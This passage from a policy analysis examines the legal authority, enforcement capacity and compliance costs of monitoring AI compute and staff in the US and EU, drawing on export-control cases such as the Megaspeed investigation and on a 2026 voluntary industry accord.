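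Inspectors can enter some "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the majority in *Patel* counted only four such industries in 45 years: alcohol, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. AI development has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, which the majority held were not closely regulated, so it would probably not qualify soon.

*Shultz* also left open some questions that matter for small groups. People, unlike corporations, have a privilege against self-incrimination, so three friends who trained a model without forming a company might refuse to file a record that would expose a crime. The ACLU argued that bank records could reveal its members and donors, which the Court called premature because the government had not asked for such information. An open-source project that had to list its contributors might raise the same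 objection with more success.

### Does the Commerce Department have the authority?

A demand that satisfies the Constitution can still fail if Congress never authorized the agency to make it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on training runs relied on the Defense Production Act. Critics questioned whether a law about industrial production for national defense could authorize permanent monitoring of an industry. No court decided the question, because the department never finalized the rule.

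The department's authority over remote access is also in doubt. WilmerHale notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over computing rented through the cloud. This suggests the bureau thought it needed a new law. An earlier version of the bill passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House has since passed a revised version, which industry groups and some foreign governments oppose.

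BIS now says that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited some of this business. The rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS reads that phrase as including chips that a Chinese company only rents. National Law Review expects this reading to surprise many companies, since BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions that limited such services. BIS has asked companies that broke the 2023 rule to come forward. A company accused of breaking it could defend itself by citing both the 2025 statement and BIS's support for the bill.

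If a court ruled that BIS could regulate the sale of chips but not the renting of their computing power, the bureau would have much less basis for requiring data centers to identify their customers' owners. The requirement to report shipments monthly would be safer, because it concerns physical goods.

### Staff records in Europe

In the European Union, a personnel record would come under the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires an employer to have a lawful basis for holding information about its staff. A legal duty to keep the record provides that basis only if the duty comes from EU or member-state law. Consent is rarely a good substitute, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The employer may collect only what the record's purpose requires and must delete it when that purpose ends.

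The EU could therefore require a roster of names, roles and dates for large training projects, if it passed a law saying so. A company that received a US order for the names of its engineers in Paris would have a weaker legal basis for complying. It would need one justification for compiling the list and another for sending it abroad.

European courts also object to collecting data about everyone in case some of it proves useful. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecom companies keep data about nearly everyone's calls for up to two years. A roster of a few hundred people working on a project above a compute threshold would be much easier to defend than a register of everyone who works in AI.

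The European Commission has other ways to learn from AI companies' staff that don't require it to hold a list of their names. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview employees during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

### How many inspectors?

BIS polices exports of every controlled product, from aircraft parts to software. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including nearly 290 additional enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Support for the bureau has fluctuated. In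 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that it already has more leads than it can follow, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Extra reports on AI chips would therefore add to the backlog of leads unless the new staff arrived first. The bureau estimates that the remote-access rule also adds about a hundred license applications a year. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds nothing in the budget request about reducing the existing backlog of applications.

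In fiscal 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks on the users of exported goods in 73 countries. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The bureau had 25 such posts when it wrote its 2027 budget request. If it had the same number in fiscal 2025, these officers averaged about 65 checks each that year.

That could be enough to watch the largest sites. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Officers could visit those three every month. But the largest dispersed network in Rahman's simulations had 4,706 sites, more than twice the number of checks BIS made worldwide for all products.

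The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, said about 35 people worked on enforcement and advised concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) says the work will probably take more than 150 people and that EU salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for recruits.

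If ten developers have trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a rough guess, 35 officials would be enough for three or four per developer. At a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, with perhaps 170 developers, each official would have to watch about five companies. Lowering the threshold to catch smaller projects would therefore leave the office with less time for each large one.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. A company risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This deters only developers that the office already knows about and sends requests to.

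### Chip controls as a test

US export controls are the closest real test of whether a government can track AI computing after a sale. Many companies believed the law allowed China to rent foreign chips, so its access to them was not simply an enforcement failure. ChinaTalk estimates, using figures it describes as illustrative, that these chips are about a fifth of all China's AI compute and a third of what the country can use for frontier training, or roughly 1.2 million H100s.

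Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range is a sign of how poor the records were. The median is more than 17 times the 8,000 chips that would let 500 small sites together perform 10²⁶ operations in a year.

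BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025, and penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These totals cover all controlled goods, and several of the largest settlements involved chipmaking equipment and design software rather than AI chips. But BIS is also pursuing criminal cases over alleged attempts to divert AI servers through third countries.

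The best-documented allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of them, which would pay for about 240,000 H100s at the price the treaty drafters used. Nobody has shown how many chips, if any, went to China.

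MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, US agents and Singaporean authorities checked a site and interviewed a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers were sent on from Malaysia to other destinations.

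On November 23, 2026, 17 months after the site visit, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to US exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Whatever caused the delay, investigators had a suspect, a seller with records and a cooperative foreign government, but took more than a year to impose a public restriction, far longer than a training run, which might last two months.

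ChinaTalk doubts that the November 2026 rule will fare better. It calls the rule a strong tool but notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, while Commerce has to enforce it. A week after the rule appeared, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ChinaTalk takes Trump's intervention as a sign that enforcement is uncertain.

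The exemption for recommender systems is another weakness. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ByteDance runs large recommender systems, so BIS would have to establish which chips serve only those systems. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the country's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A rule that stopped half of the rented compute would therefore cause about five months less delay than one that stopped all of it.

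Buyers can answer every question and still submit false paperwork. CFR's *New AI Chip Export Policy*, an analysis of certifications for chip sales to China, says Commerce has few means of proving that a certification was knowingly false. BIS can instead put pressure on governments. It has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten their access to US technology, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). That threat might persuade a government that depends on US chips to act against evasion, but it would also strain relations with the governments whose police BIS needs for site visits.

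### Who bears the cost?

Large cloud companies already keep most of the data that a compute log would contain. Similarly, most of the banks in *Shultz* had long kept the required records voluntarily. The Treasury's first rules made banks copy every check, but after consulting them, it limited the requirement to checks above $100.

A university has a harder task, because hundreds of people may share one cluster. The cluster's software can log their jobs automatically, but somebody has to record what each job was for. If researchers ran 200,000 jobs a year and took 30 seconds to classify each one, this would take nearly 1,700 hours, close to a full-time post. Exempting jobs below a certain number of chip-hours would remove most of that work, but a group that wanted to hide a large job could then split it into exempt ones.

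Volunteers in several countries may build an open-source model that nobody clearly owns. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed better government information about AI but objected to the 2024 proposal's demand for details of who owns and possesses a model. It feared that reporting duties would discourage volunteers from taking part, and wanted the government to use performance instead of compute as the trigger for reporting.

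Large companies worry more about secrecy. A rival who read a detailed compute log could see which projects were growing and guess when the next model would be ready. A single break-in at a central government database would expose the whole industry's plans to spies.

Leaving the logs with the companies until something justifies a request would reduce both risks. Bank records under *Shultz* and the EU's model documentation work this way. The justification could be a whistleblower's report, an electricity reading that doesn't match the declared work, or a chip delivery to a company with no declared cluster. To stop a company from rewriting its log after a request, the regulator could have it deposit a hash of the log every month, but this would not help if the entries were false from the start.

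The drawback is that some violations produce no trigger. Only a comparison of two providers' records connected Alder and Birch, so a regulator would still need a short summary from every large provider.

### A voluntary accord and a new Congress

The White House prefers to let companies check themselves. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord says that turning these steps into law may make sense over time.

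On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for its internal controls, Reuters reports. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The announced milestones don't include compute logs, staff rosters or reports to a regulator. An auditor could still ask for such records, but a developer that didn't sign has no commitments to audit.

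The Congress that meets in January 2027 may want more. Lau and colleagues forecast that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In the Senate, 56 is four short of the votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and both numbers are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring expects a possible vote on AI chip exports before the new members arrive, and leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Rules for tracking chips sent to China therefore have better prospects than rules for tracking AI training in the United States.

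Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Congressional committees can subpoena company records without waiting for a new law, and Senate Democrats have promised to examine Nvidia's leadership and the administration's handling of chip exports. Without a law requiring companies to keep logs, though, a committee could obtain only those they had kept anyway.
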